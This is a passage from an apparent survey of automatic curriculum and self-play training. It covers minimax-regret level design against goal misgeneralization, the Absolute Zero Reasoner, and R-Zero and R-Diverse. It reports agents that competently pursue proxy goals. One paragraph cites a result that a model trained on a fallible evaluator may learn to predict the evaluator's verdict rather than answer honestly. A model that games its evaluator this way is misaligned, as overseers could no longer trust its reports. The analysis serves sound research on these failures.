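Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize the same idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal scores more than $C$ below the best possible score on the true goal. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the true one, so training there never penalizes the proxy.

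The first theorem concerns ordinary training on a fixed distribution, with scores between 0 and 1. Real training doesn't find the exact optimum, so any policy that scores within $\varepsilon$ of it counts as acceptable. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true reward. For example, if one training maze in a thousand is distinguishing, training that stops within 0.001 of the best score could produce a mouse that never looks for cheese. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

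The second theorem replaces average score with worst-case regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, it loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on *any* mixture of the available levels. Because the policy can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, so its average regret on any mixture is also at most $\varepsilon$.

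Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every possible mixture must have worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. If the adversary finds slightly less than the maximum regret, the guarantee weakens by the difference.

### What happened in training

The group tested this in three grid worlds, each with a mouse in a maze.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, as in the illustration.
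- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time on them.

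The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at zero and at 100%. The experiments compared domain randomization with two methods that came after PAIRED and also select levels by regret. They did not include PAIRED itself. Prioritized level replay stores the random levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

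Each method ran with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate takes the best score any version of the agent got on the level and subtracts the current average. The oracle estimate instead uses the best achievable score, computed with a graph algorithm written for each environment.

Domain randomization learned the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The share needed evidently varies a lot between environments, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun may not be enough elsewhere. Both regret-based methods learned to seek the cheese in Cheese in the Corner at 1%, with either estimate. ACCEL with the oracle learned the intended goal in all three environments at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000.

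Two further measurements support the explanation. The agents that failed on distinguishing levels did well on ordinary ones and scored highly on the proxy goal, so they were competent but pursued the wrong goal. As the illustration predicts, the regret-based methods also increased $p$ by training on distinguishing levels more often than these levels occurred in the underlying distribution, except in Keys and Chests with the practical estimate.

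The regret-based methods had the advantage of nearly twice as much computing time per run, because they play extra levels just to estimate regret. But extra training alone doesn't seem to close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization trained for 1,500 million steps and still did worse at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that looked only for levels with low scores, as in minimax training. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of those from the generator of ordinary levels. The agents then failed even on ordinary mazes. These results support Dennis and colleagues' argument for regret in a different set of experiments.

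When the training distribution barely separates two goals, factors other than the choice of levels, such as the format of the input, can determine which goal the agent learns. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent received the position of the dish in six identical input channels and the position of the cheese in one. The experimenters did this to make the dish an easier goal to learn. When they used one channel for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust when only a small share of levels distinguished the two goals.

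### Where the method failed

The worst failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels in this environment have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score on them by luck. The best recorded score was therefore too low, which made these levels appear to have little regret. The paper suggests that ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse, since bad estimates could mislead it more than they could mislead simple replay.

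The methods also failed when training contained no distinguishing levels and the edits could not create any. When edits could move the cheese to a random place, ACCEL could learn the right goal even from a starting distribution with no distinguishing levels. Whether the method can work therefore depends on the editing rules that a person writes.

### What the argument needs

When different goals earn the same reward on the tasks seen so far, whoever sets the task distribution can decide which one is learned. In the regret-based systems, the designer does this indirectly, by rewarding the proposer for regret, which makes mazes with the cheese outside the corner turn up more often. This favours the intended goal only if three conditions hold.

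The first is a good estimate of regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the estimates then in use tracked the agent's success rate, not its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that exact regret requires the optimal policy, which is unavailable in complex environments, and uses learnability instead. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates still miss challenging levels, and propose one that does better. The oracle results in the cheese experiments are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a developer could expect today.

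Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that, in the longer run, more capable AI systems should also make more capable adversaries, which would be better at finding or building the rare levels that expose a wrong goal. It seems plausible that such adversaries would search better, but one with a biased estimate of regret will also be better at finding the levels where the estimate is wrong. ACCEL's trouble in Keys and Chests may be an early case of this.

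The second condition is that the proposer can create levels on which the goals call for different behavior. If the maze format always puts the cheese in the corner, no proposer reward will help. The mouse must also be able to see where the cheese is. If it couldn't, and the cheese really was in the corner 99.9% of the time, heading for the corner first would be sensible. A proposer that moved the cheese in half the mazes would then teach the mouse a worse way to search. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* makes the general point that in partly hidden or random environments, the best policy can depend on how often things really occur, and a curriculum changes those frequencies during training.

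Hidden information also weakens the second theorem, because there may be no policy with zero regret everywhere. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary can then get stuck on levels where the agent's regret can't fall further. Learning stalls, even if the agent could still improve on other levels. Their refinement of minimax regret lets training continue.

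The third condition is that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption and note that in practice rewards may be wrong in these rare cases. A proposer rewarded for regret can make the damage from a wrong reward worse. Suppose a bug in the maze software gives the reward for reaching the corner whenever the cheese is somewhere else. A cheese-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 on those mazes, so the proposer supplies more of them, and training teaches the mouse to seek the corner.

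For language models, the equivalent of the bug is a judge that makes mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on a fallible evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Choosing better tasks doesn't solve this problem, because an honest model and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict earn different rewards only where the evaluator is wrong, and on those tasks the honest model earns less. If a proposer were rewarded for regret as measured by that evaluator, it would look for those tasks and train the model to stop being honest.

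## Absolute Zero Reasoner: a language model that writes and solves its own coding tasks

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025, uses a single language model to propose coding tasks and solve them. Training in either role changes the same parameters. The system uses Python to produce answer keys and grade answers, which is more dependable than using a human or model because running a program shows exactly what it returns.

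### Three tasks from one program

Suppose a program adds up the odd numbers in a list, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 4. The system can turn this program, input and output into three types of task.

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Python accepts any input that produces 4, so [1, 3] is as good as [1, 2, 3].
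- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a message from the proposer, and writes a program. Python tests this program on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen, which makes it harder to succeed by just listing the known answers.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. For induction, the system picks an existing program, and the proposer writes the message and new inputs for that program. The proposer never has to supply an answer, so it can write tasks it couldn't solve.

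### From one seed to a stream of tasks

Zhao and colleagues started the system with a single triplet, whose program is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They note that the model could have started without it. Before any training, the model writes more triplets until it has four batches' worth. After that, each request for a new deduction or abduction task includes six earlier triplets, picked at random. Each training step calls for 64 tasks of each type, so a full run of 500 steps involves up to 96,000 proposals.

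The task filter then rejects programs that crash, use any of 15 banned Python modules, or give different outputs on two runs. The two-run test is there because the verifier can't grade a program whose answer keeps changing. A program that flipped a fair coin would pass this test half the time, but the ban on Python's random-number module already excludes the most obvious programs of this kind.

The system adds every valid triplet to the collection it uses for examples in later prompts, even if the proposer received no reward for it. If the proposer writes too few valid tasks for a batch, the system fills the rest of the batch with older ones.

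The filter doesn't check whether a task is worth solving. Some programs contained variables that gave the answer away. Removing these variables made performance worse, so Zhao and colleagues kept them. Removing the comments from the programs also hurt performance significantly. They suggest this may be because the comments contain hints from the proposer that make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

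### One objective, but separate rewards

The paper writes the training objective for both roles as a single formula:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta^{\text{propose}}(\cdot\mid z),\;(x,y^\star)\sim f_e(\cdot\mid\tau)}\big[r^{\text{propose}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^{\text{solve}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r^{\text{solve}}]\big]\Big]$$

Here $z$ stands for the examples in the prompt and $\tau$ for the proposal. The function $f_e$ is the step where Python turns the proposal into a question $x$ with a correct answer $y^\star$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. The parameters $\theta$ now affect both the tasks and the answers.

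Taken literally, the formula gives the model little reason to write hard tasks. Let $s$ be the solver's success rate on a task. If the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the proposer reward is $1-s$, so with $\lambda=1$ the two rewards add up to $1-s+s=1$, however hard the task is. The total is also 1 for a task the solver always solves, and is lower only for a task it never solves.

The actual training avoids this problem by rewarding each role only for its own text. The solver is rewarded for raising $s$, and the proposer for writing tasks on which $s$ is low but not zero. Zhao and colleagues observed that when one role's rewards rose, the other's often fell. A wrong answer in the right format gets −0.5, and a badly formatted response gets −1, as does a proposal that fails the filter, which counts as badly formatted.

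The updates score answers as GRPO does, but use a separate mean and standard deviation for each of the six combinations of role and task type. With one shared mean, almost all answers to easy types of task would get positive scores and almost all answers to hard types would get negative ones. If half of the deduction answers in a batch are right and the other half are wrong but well formatted, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one scores −1.

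GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same task, so a task that the solver always fails produces no update. The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses the average for the task's type instead. Wrong answers to such a task still score below that average, and training makes them less likely. The solver can therefore learn from tasks it always fails, if the proposer writes them.

### What the learnability reward pays for

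With eight attempts at each task, the proposer earns 0.875 for a single success, 0.5 for four, and nothing for zero or eight. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the expected pay over $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

The first term is the average failure rate. The second removes the reward when all $n$ attempts fail.

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected pay over 8 attempts |
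|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 |

The proposer's expected reward is highest for tasks the solver gets right about 26% of the time. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) finds a similar peak, at around 20%, for a different proposer reward that also uses eight attempts. It adds that much of the difference between reward formulas disappears in expectation.

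This calculation also applies to the corner-seeking mouse. As long as the mouse never reaches cheese outside the corner, the proposer gets no reward for the mazes that would expose its mistake.

If the mouse instead reaches the cheese 10% of the time when the cheese isn't in the corner, the expected reward for these mazes rises to 0.47, which encourages the proposer to write more of them. At 1%, the expected reward is only 0.07. A learnability reward can therefore expose a mistake that the model makes most of the time, but not one that it makes every time. The designer can partly control this by adjusting how random the model's answers are.

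Even then, training may favor other tasks. A long maze with the cheese in its usual corner gives the proposer a reward of 0.65 if the mouse solves it 26% of the time, more than the revealing maze gives at 10%. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that a reward based on the success rate can't distinguish between equally difficult tasks that exercise different skills. The same paper describes the original training loop as giving a fixed penalty for tasks that the solver always or never solves, instead of the zero in the published formula. A penalty would push the proposer away from mazes that the mouse always fails.

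Zhao and colleagues introduce the learnability reward as the improvement they expect from training on a task, but its formula contains only the solver's success rate. For example, a program could scramble its input in thousands of steps and then return one of four values. A solver that can only guess would be right a quarter of the time, and the proposer would receive nearly the maximum reward for a task that teaches almost nothing. The banned list includes hashlib, a module that would make such programs easy to write because it turns any input into a random-looking code.

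*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* argues that a sufficiently intelligent proposer has several dominant strategies that leave the solver with nothing useful to learn. The paper calls one a tunnel-vision challenger and says it also affects Absolute Zero.

### False beliefs that survive self-play

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to misread two phrases. It took "at most n" to mean "fewer than n", and it counted "the k-th smallest" from zero, so it took the "first smallest" number to be the second smallest. The model then wrote tasks, attempted each one eight times, and trained on its correct solutions to the tasks it had solved one to seven times. An earlier copy of the model, without the planted errors, wrote the programs for the answer key, which was mostly right.

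Before self-play, the model gave the misreading of "at most" in 75% to 92% of its answers and the right reading in only 3% to 5%. After three rounds, the right reading rose to between 23% and 58% in four runs. The other error was present in at least 99% of answers. In one run of six rounds, its frequency barely changed because the model almost never gave a right answer, so the filter admitted almost no tasks that could correct the error. In another run, the error became less common after a slow start.

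So this kind of training can fail to expose a belief that the model holds nearly every time, though not necessarily forever. The Absolute Zero Reasoner may be somewhat less prone to this problem, because it doesn't filter tasks by success rate and its solver also trains on tasks that it always fails.

The source of the answer key also mattered. When Chauhan and colleagues computed the key by running the misled model's own program, the key contained the misreading of "at most" in every task they checked. The right reading never rose above 3%. Running a program in Python shows what the program does, but not whether that matches the description in words.

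Deduction and abduction tasks avoid this problem because they are about the program itself. Training on answer keys produced by running code also reduced mistakes about how Python works. For example, the original model would round 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to 54, the nearest even number. The model made this kind of rounding mistake 61% of the time and a mistake about dividing negative numbers 41% of the time. After training, both rates were between 4% and 19%.

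Induction tasks are more vulnerable to wording errors because the proposer writes the accompanying message, and Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on it. If the message says "at most 7" but the program counts only numbers below 7, a solver that reads "at most 7" as "below 7" will pass the Python check and be rewarded.

As the models in the study by Chauhan and colleagues corrected an earlier mistake and learned that "at most" includes the limit, they began to overcount when the limit wasn't in the list. For example, when asked how many numbers in [3, 5, 9] are at most 6, such a model might count the 9 and answer 3 instead of 2. In the third round, models overcounted in 18% to 38% of answers to questions of this type.

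Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks the misled models wrote covered this case. When the researchers explicitly asked for such tasks, the misled model wrote none in the 2,061 attempts they could check. They didn't test whether this gap caused the new mistake. The situation resembles CoinRun, where the training levels fitted both the right goal and a wrong one, but here the proposer could have written better tasks and did not.

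### Results in 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, all written by people. The overall score is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
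| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The paper's main claim is that the Absolute Zero Reasoner trained from the 7B Coder model, which scored 50.4, beat every comparable model trained on human-written problems. The best of those, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6, but it started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner trained from that model scored only 46.8. Training on curated data also did slightly better on Llama, scoring 20.5 against 19.2. Self-written tasks did better when both methods started from the Coder model, where two models trained on 22,000 curated coding examples scored 42.4 and 44.3. These results suggest that self-written tasks can compete with human-written ones, but not that they are generally better.

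The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, because all the training tasks were about code. The 7B Coder model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, while six models trained on curated coding data gained 0.65 on average. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since four of the six started from versions of Qwen that had already been trained further and had less to gain. But the two that started from the Coder model gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points, so something in the self-play training seems to have helped.

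Part of the gain may have come from the starting model, as probably happened in the experiments with spurious rewards. The Coder models fit this explanation fairly well. The 14B version started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B version and gained the most, which could mean that it already had abilities that its starting score didn't reflect.

Larger models gained more overall, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion, and 13.2 at 14 billion. Nearly all of this pattern comes from mathematics, since the coding gains did not rise steadily with size (3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points). Three models from one family are too few to establish how the method scales.

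Some of the scores are noisy. AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year, so the 7B Coder model's rise from 6.7 to 20.0 on the 2024 edition means four more correct answers. Its rise from 54.0 to 72.6 on MATH500 is better evidence because that test has 500 questions. Scores on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, however, fell from 73.2 to 71.3 for the ordinary 7B model and from 78.0 to 70.7 for the ordinary 14B model.

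### How much the proposer's training adds

To find out which parts of the system matter, Zhao and colleagues removed some of them and trained the ordinary 7B model again.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| No training for the proposer | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier triplets in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
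| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Removing the proposer's reward lowered the score by only 1.4 points. The model had started at 39.8, so this version still gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full system. The designers' choice of task types and their decision to put earlier triplets in the prompt each made a bigger difference.

*CompassPlay* later found something similar in a replication that trained the 7B Coder model for 200 steps and used a somewhat different set of benchmarks. With the learnability reward, the model averaged 56.9 in coding and 47.7 in mathematics over three runs. A single run without proposer training reached 55.0 in coding and 48.0 in mathematics. The reward may have helped a little with coding, but there is no sign that it helped with mathematics.

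In both experiments, the "untrained" proposer shared its parameters with a solver that kept learning, so its proposals could still change. This may explain why *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) found a much larger effect when it froze the proposer in another system. The questions stagnated in difficulty and diversity, and the solver soon stopped improving. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports an intermediate result for a system that writes and solves optimization problems. Training the proposer helped, but removing the solver's training was among the changes that hurt accuracy most.

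The choice of proposer reward can matter more than its small effect in the Absolute Zero Reasoner suggests. *CompassPlay* replaced the learnability reward with one that favours tasks likely to help with a chosen set of reference problems. For each proposed task, it computes how the solver's parameters would have to change to make a correct solution more likely. It does the same for the reference problems, and rewards the proposer when the two changes point in a similar direction. The averages rose to 58.4 in coding and 50.4 in mathematics with just 32 problems from a mathematics dataset as the reference.

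Those 32 problems influenced training only through the proposer reward. The solver never trained on them, and the proposer never received them as input. A designer could use this method to steer a self-written curriculum towards chosen skills, but doing so would reintroduce some human-written problems.

### Does self-play go beyond the base model?

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) looked more closely at what the training changes. They trained the 3B and 7B Coder models with the Absolute Zero code and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is right.

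The share of problems solved within $k$ attempts mostly shows how reliable a model is when $k$ is small, and shows which problems it can solve at all when $k$ is large. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2%, while the trained model solves them 90% and 0.1% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 11%. With 100 attempts, the base model averages 93% and the trained model only 55%, because training has made correct solutions to the second problem so rare.

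Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The trained models did better than the base models at small $k$ and worse at large $k$, but the difference at large $k$ was not statistically significant. They conclude that self-play mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but also with self-play having no effect at large $k$.

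They also offer a formal argument, which builds on earlier work by Wu and colleagues. If training only reweights the answers that the model samples, the probability of an answer $y$ to a task $x$ changes as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

where $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the reward and $Z_t$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If an answer starts with a probability of zero, multiplying by a weight can never change that. It doesn't matter who writes the tasks. According to Chae and colleagues, the model can escape this limit only if something else changes, for example if its training includes answers from another source, or if it gets more capacity or new tools.

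However, a language model normally gives every possible sequence of words a probability above zero, so the strict version of the argument rules out almost nothing. A second version covers answers with tiny probabilities and limits the growth of their total probability to some factor $C$ per step. This limit compounds, so if $C$ were 1.1, the limit after 500 steps would be about $5\times10^{20}$ times the starting value.

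The formula also treats each task separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all tasks, so practice on easy problems can make the solution to a hard one more likely before the model has sampled that solution. The argument is a good reason not to expect wholly new abilities from self-play, but it doesn't prove they can't develop.

The proposed tasks got harder during training. Chae and colleagues collected 800 deduction tasks from different points in training and had the trained model and the base model attempt each one eight times. Success rates were lower on later tasks, and the trained model wrote longer answers to them. Zhao and colleagues also found that the proposed programs became more complex and varied, even though the proposer reward measures neither property.

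Chae and colleagues tried a different target for difficulty, using the proposer reward $1-2\,|s-0.5|$, which is highest when the solver's success rate $s$ is 0.5. Final accuracy fell by 2%. They say this suggests that the exact shape of the reward matters less than other parts of the system, which is consistent with the small change in score when the proposer wasn't trained.

They also found that the model's outputs became less varied as training went on. They measured this with entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next words. Entropy fell less in a 3B model whose proposer they didn't train. Falling entropy could make mistakes harder to find. If the mouse that reaches the cheese 10% of the time becomes more predictable and reaches it only 1% of the time, the proposer's expected reward for the revealing mazes falls from 0.47 to 0.07.

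### What people supplied to a system with "zero data"

The paper's title refers to reasoning with "zero data", and Zhao and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the approach works without "any external data". In the abstract of the version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they narrow this to "any external human or distillation data", but they still write elsewhere in that abstract that the system trained entirely without external data. Distillation data is text from another model that the learner imitates.

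The claim is nearly accurate for the reinforcement learning stage. Apart from the seed function, the training tasks included no human-written questions or answers, though people supplied much else.

- **Pretraining.** The Qwen and Llama models had already learned from huge amounts of text and code, much of it written by people. The Coder version of the 7B model gained more than the ordinary one, which suggests that this earlier training matters.
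- **The prompts.** People wrote the instructions for the proposer. These ask for programs that need "deep algorithmic reasoning", suggest ingredients such as trees, graphs and dynamic programming, and describe the result as an I.Q. test. Further prompts tell the solver how to approach each type of task.
- **Python.** People designed the language whose behaviour determines every right answer, and wrote the code that compares answers.
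- **The training rules.** The task types, filter, rewards and penalties all came from the researchers.
- **The benchmarks.** People wrote the problems that Zhao and colleagues used to judge the trained models and to decide which versions of the system were worth keeping.

The researchers also tried several additions that they left out of the final system. In one, they told the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, but it often just returned the old program's result. Extra rewards for complexity or variety made no significant difference, and neither did a fourth task type, in which the solver predicted error messages.

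The researchers also tried starting with human-written programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, instead of programs the model had written. Coding scores were higher at first but ended up about the same, and mathematics scores ended up lower. Human-written starting programs therefore gave no lasting advantage in this one comparison. The comparison doesn't show how the system would do without any human data, because the model had already learned to program from code that people wrote.

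## R-Zero: grading by majority vote, and what happens when the task filter is removed

The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses Python to compute its answer keys, so it can train only on tasks whose answers can be found by running a program. Ordinary math word problems don't come with such a program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the solver attempt each question several times and uses its most common answer as the key, even if that answer is wrong.

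### How R-Zero works

R-Zero makes two copies of one base model and trains one as the proposer and the other as the solver. Training one doesn't change the other's parameters, whereas the Absolute Zero Reasoner uses the same parameters for both roles. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each of them ten times.
2. The program rewards the proposer according to how far the ten answers agree, and updates it. The solver stays fixed during this phase.
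3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the task filter keeps a question only if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one.
4. The solver trains on the questions that remain. It earns 1 for giving the majority answer and 0 for anything else.

The proposer reward for a question in the right format is

$$r=\max\Big(0,\;1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|-\frac{|C|}{B}\Big)$$

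Here $\hat p$ is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The first part of the reward is 1, its maximum, if five answers match, 0.4 if eight match, and 0 if all ten match. The last term penalizes repetition. The program groups the $B$ questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share, and $|C|$ is the size of the question's group. If a group makes up a fifth of the batch, each question in it loses 0.2.

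Huang and colleagues call $\hat p$ the solver's empirical accuracy, but it only measures agreement among the solver's answers. Suppose a badly worded question has two sensible readings, and five of the ten answers follow each. The proposer gets the maximum reward for this question, and the filter admits it. Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also serves as quality control, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or that its label is unreliable. But the filter should only catch ambiguous questions whose answers scatter widely, such as one that gets ten different answers.

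The theoretical case for aiming at one half has a similar gap. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, the paper cites a lower bound on the distance between the current solver and an optimal one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S\,\|\,S^*)\;\ge\;\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how random the solver's answers stay. The bound is largest at $p=0.5$, so questions of that difficulty should leave the solver with the most to learn. But "optimal" here means optimal for the reward in use, and R-Zero rewards matching the majority vote, so the bound is just as large when the majority is wrong.

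Voting also tends to reinforce the solver's most common answer. If the solver answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote of ten about 63% of the time, the right answer wins about 17% of the time, and the rest are ties. Training on that vote will usually make the solver give the wrong answer more often, which makes it more likely to win the next vote.

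*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), published the same month as R-Zero, also trains a proposer and a solver by reinforcement learning. The designer restricts the proposer to a specified topic, such as arithmetic. The method adapts OpenAI's version of asymmetric self-play (the Alice and Bob setup), which was developed for robotic manipulation.

### Gains, and labels that got worse

Huang and colleagues ran three iterations on four models. The OctoThinker models descend from Llama 3.1. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

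| Starting model | Before training | Questions from an untrained proposer | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

Every model improved at every iteration, but the two Qwen models made more than three quarters of their total gain in the first iteration. The 4B model also gained 7.5 points on general-reasoning benchmarks, although the proposer's prompt was mostly about mathematics.

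Training the proposer seems to have mattered more for R-Zero than for the Absolute Zero Reasoner. After one iteration, the 4B model gained 5.5 points with a trained proposer and 1.8 with an untrained one. On OctoThinker-3B, the two scores differed by only about a quarter of a point.

The same 4B model scored 49.0 when it trained only on labelled mathematics problems, almost the same as R-Zero's 49.1, though scores elsewhere in the paper slightly favour the labelled problems. Training on the labelled problems after R-Zero worked better than either alone. The 4B model reached 51.3 when this training followed the second R-Zero iteration, but only 49.6 when it followed the third. Although the third iteration had raised the model's score, it left the model a worse starting point for further training. This didn't happen with the 8B model.

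Incorrect labels may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 of the proposer's questions after each iteration, had GPT-4o answer them, and treated its answers as correct. The majority label agreed with GPT-4o on 79% of the questions that passed the filter in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, presumably more of them on harder questions, so its errors could account for some of the decline.

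The questions probably got harder. The solver from the first iteration got 59% of the first set right, 53% of the second, and 47% of the third. The untrained base model's scores were less regular, at 48%, 52.5% and 44%. The final solver beat the base model by 13 points on the first set (61% to 48%) but by only one point on the second (53.5% to 52.5%). With 200 questions in each set, differences of three or four points could easily be chance, but the gap between these two gains suggests that the solver learned less from the later questions.

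*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) tries to improve the signal in R-Zero's proposer reward by adding a term for disagreement between several variants of the solver. This uses more information than one solver's uncertainty. However, variants of one model may still all make the same mistake, and measuring their disagreement can't distinguish that from all of them being correct.

### Questions that differ only in wording

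R-Zero stops improving soon after the third iteration. Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran it for five iterations in *R-Diverse*. The 4B model's score fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost exactly where it had started, and the 8B model's score fell from its peak of 54.7 to 53.1.

Their diagnosis is that R-Zero's questions only look varied. Consider a farm with 10 animals, all chickens or rabbits, and 28 legs. Now consider a car park with 10 vehicles, all motorcycles or cars, and 28 wheels. The two questions share few words, so BLEU places them far apart. Both come down to the same pair of equations,

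$$x+y=10,\qquad 2x+4y=28$$

and a solver that can do one can do the other. The repetition penalty has a second weakness, which is that it compares questions only within the current batch. The proposer can write the chicken question again in the next iteration without losing any reward.

In R-Zero's training, the repetition penalty fell steadily while repetition rose, both within and between iterations. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each new question was equivalent in meaning to any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

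R-Diverse measures repetition differently. A separate coding model translates each question into a short Python program that solves it, replacing names such as "chickens" with neutral variables. A second model turns each program into a list of numbers, and the penalty depends on how close two lists are. The system keeps the lists from all earlier iterations, so a new question loses reward for being close to any one old question or to the old questions on average. Old questions also make up about 30% of the solver's training set, to keep the solver from forgetting.

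With these changes, the 4B model was still improving at the fifth iteration, when it reached 52.6, and the 8B model reached 56.5. Removing the penalty for resembling earlier questions lowered the 4B model's score by 2.7 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. The duplicate share fell from 59% to 53%, well below R-Zero's, but GPT-4o still judged more than half of the new questions to be repeats.

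R-Diverse kept the majority-vote labels, so bad labels alone can't have made R-Zero's decline inevitable. Repetition probably accounts for much of it. But R-Diverse's better questions may also have received better labels, and Li and colleagues don't report how often those labels were right.

The designer decides what counts as a new task in both systems. The same was true of POET, whose designers picked units that made gaps count as twice as novel as stumps. An R-Zero proposer trained on BLEU learned to vary the story, and one trained on similarity between programs learned to vary the procedure somewhat more. Neither measure depends on whether a question would expose one of the solver's mistakes.

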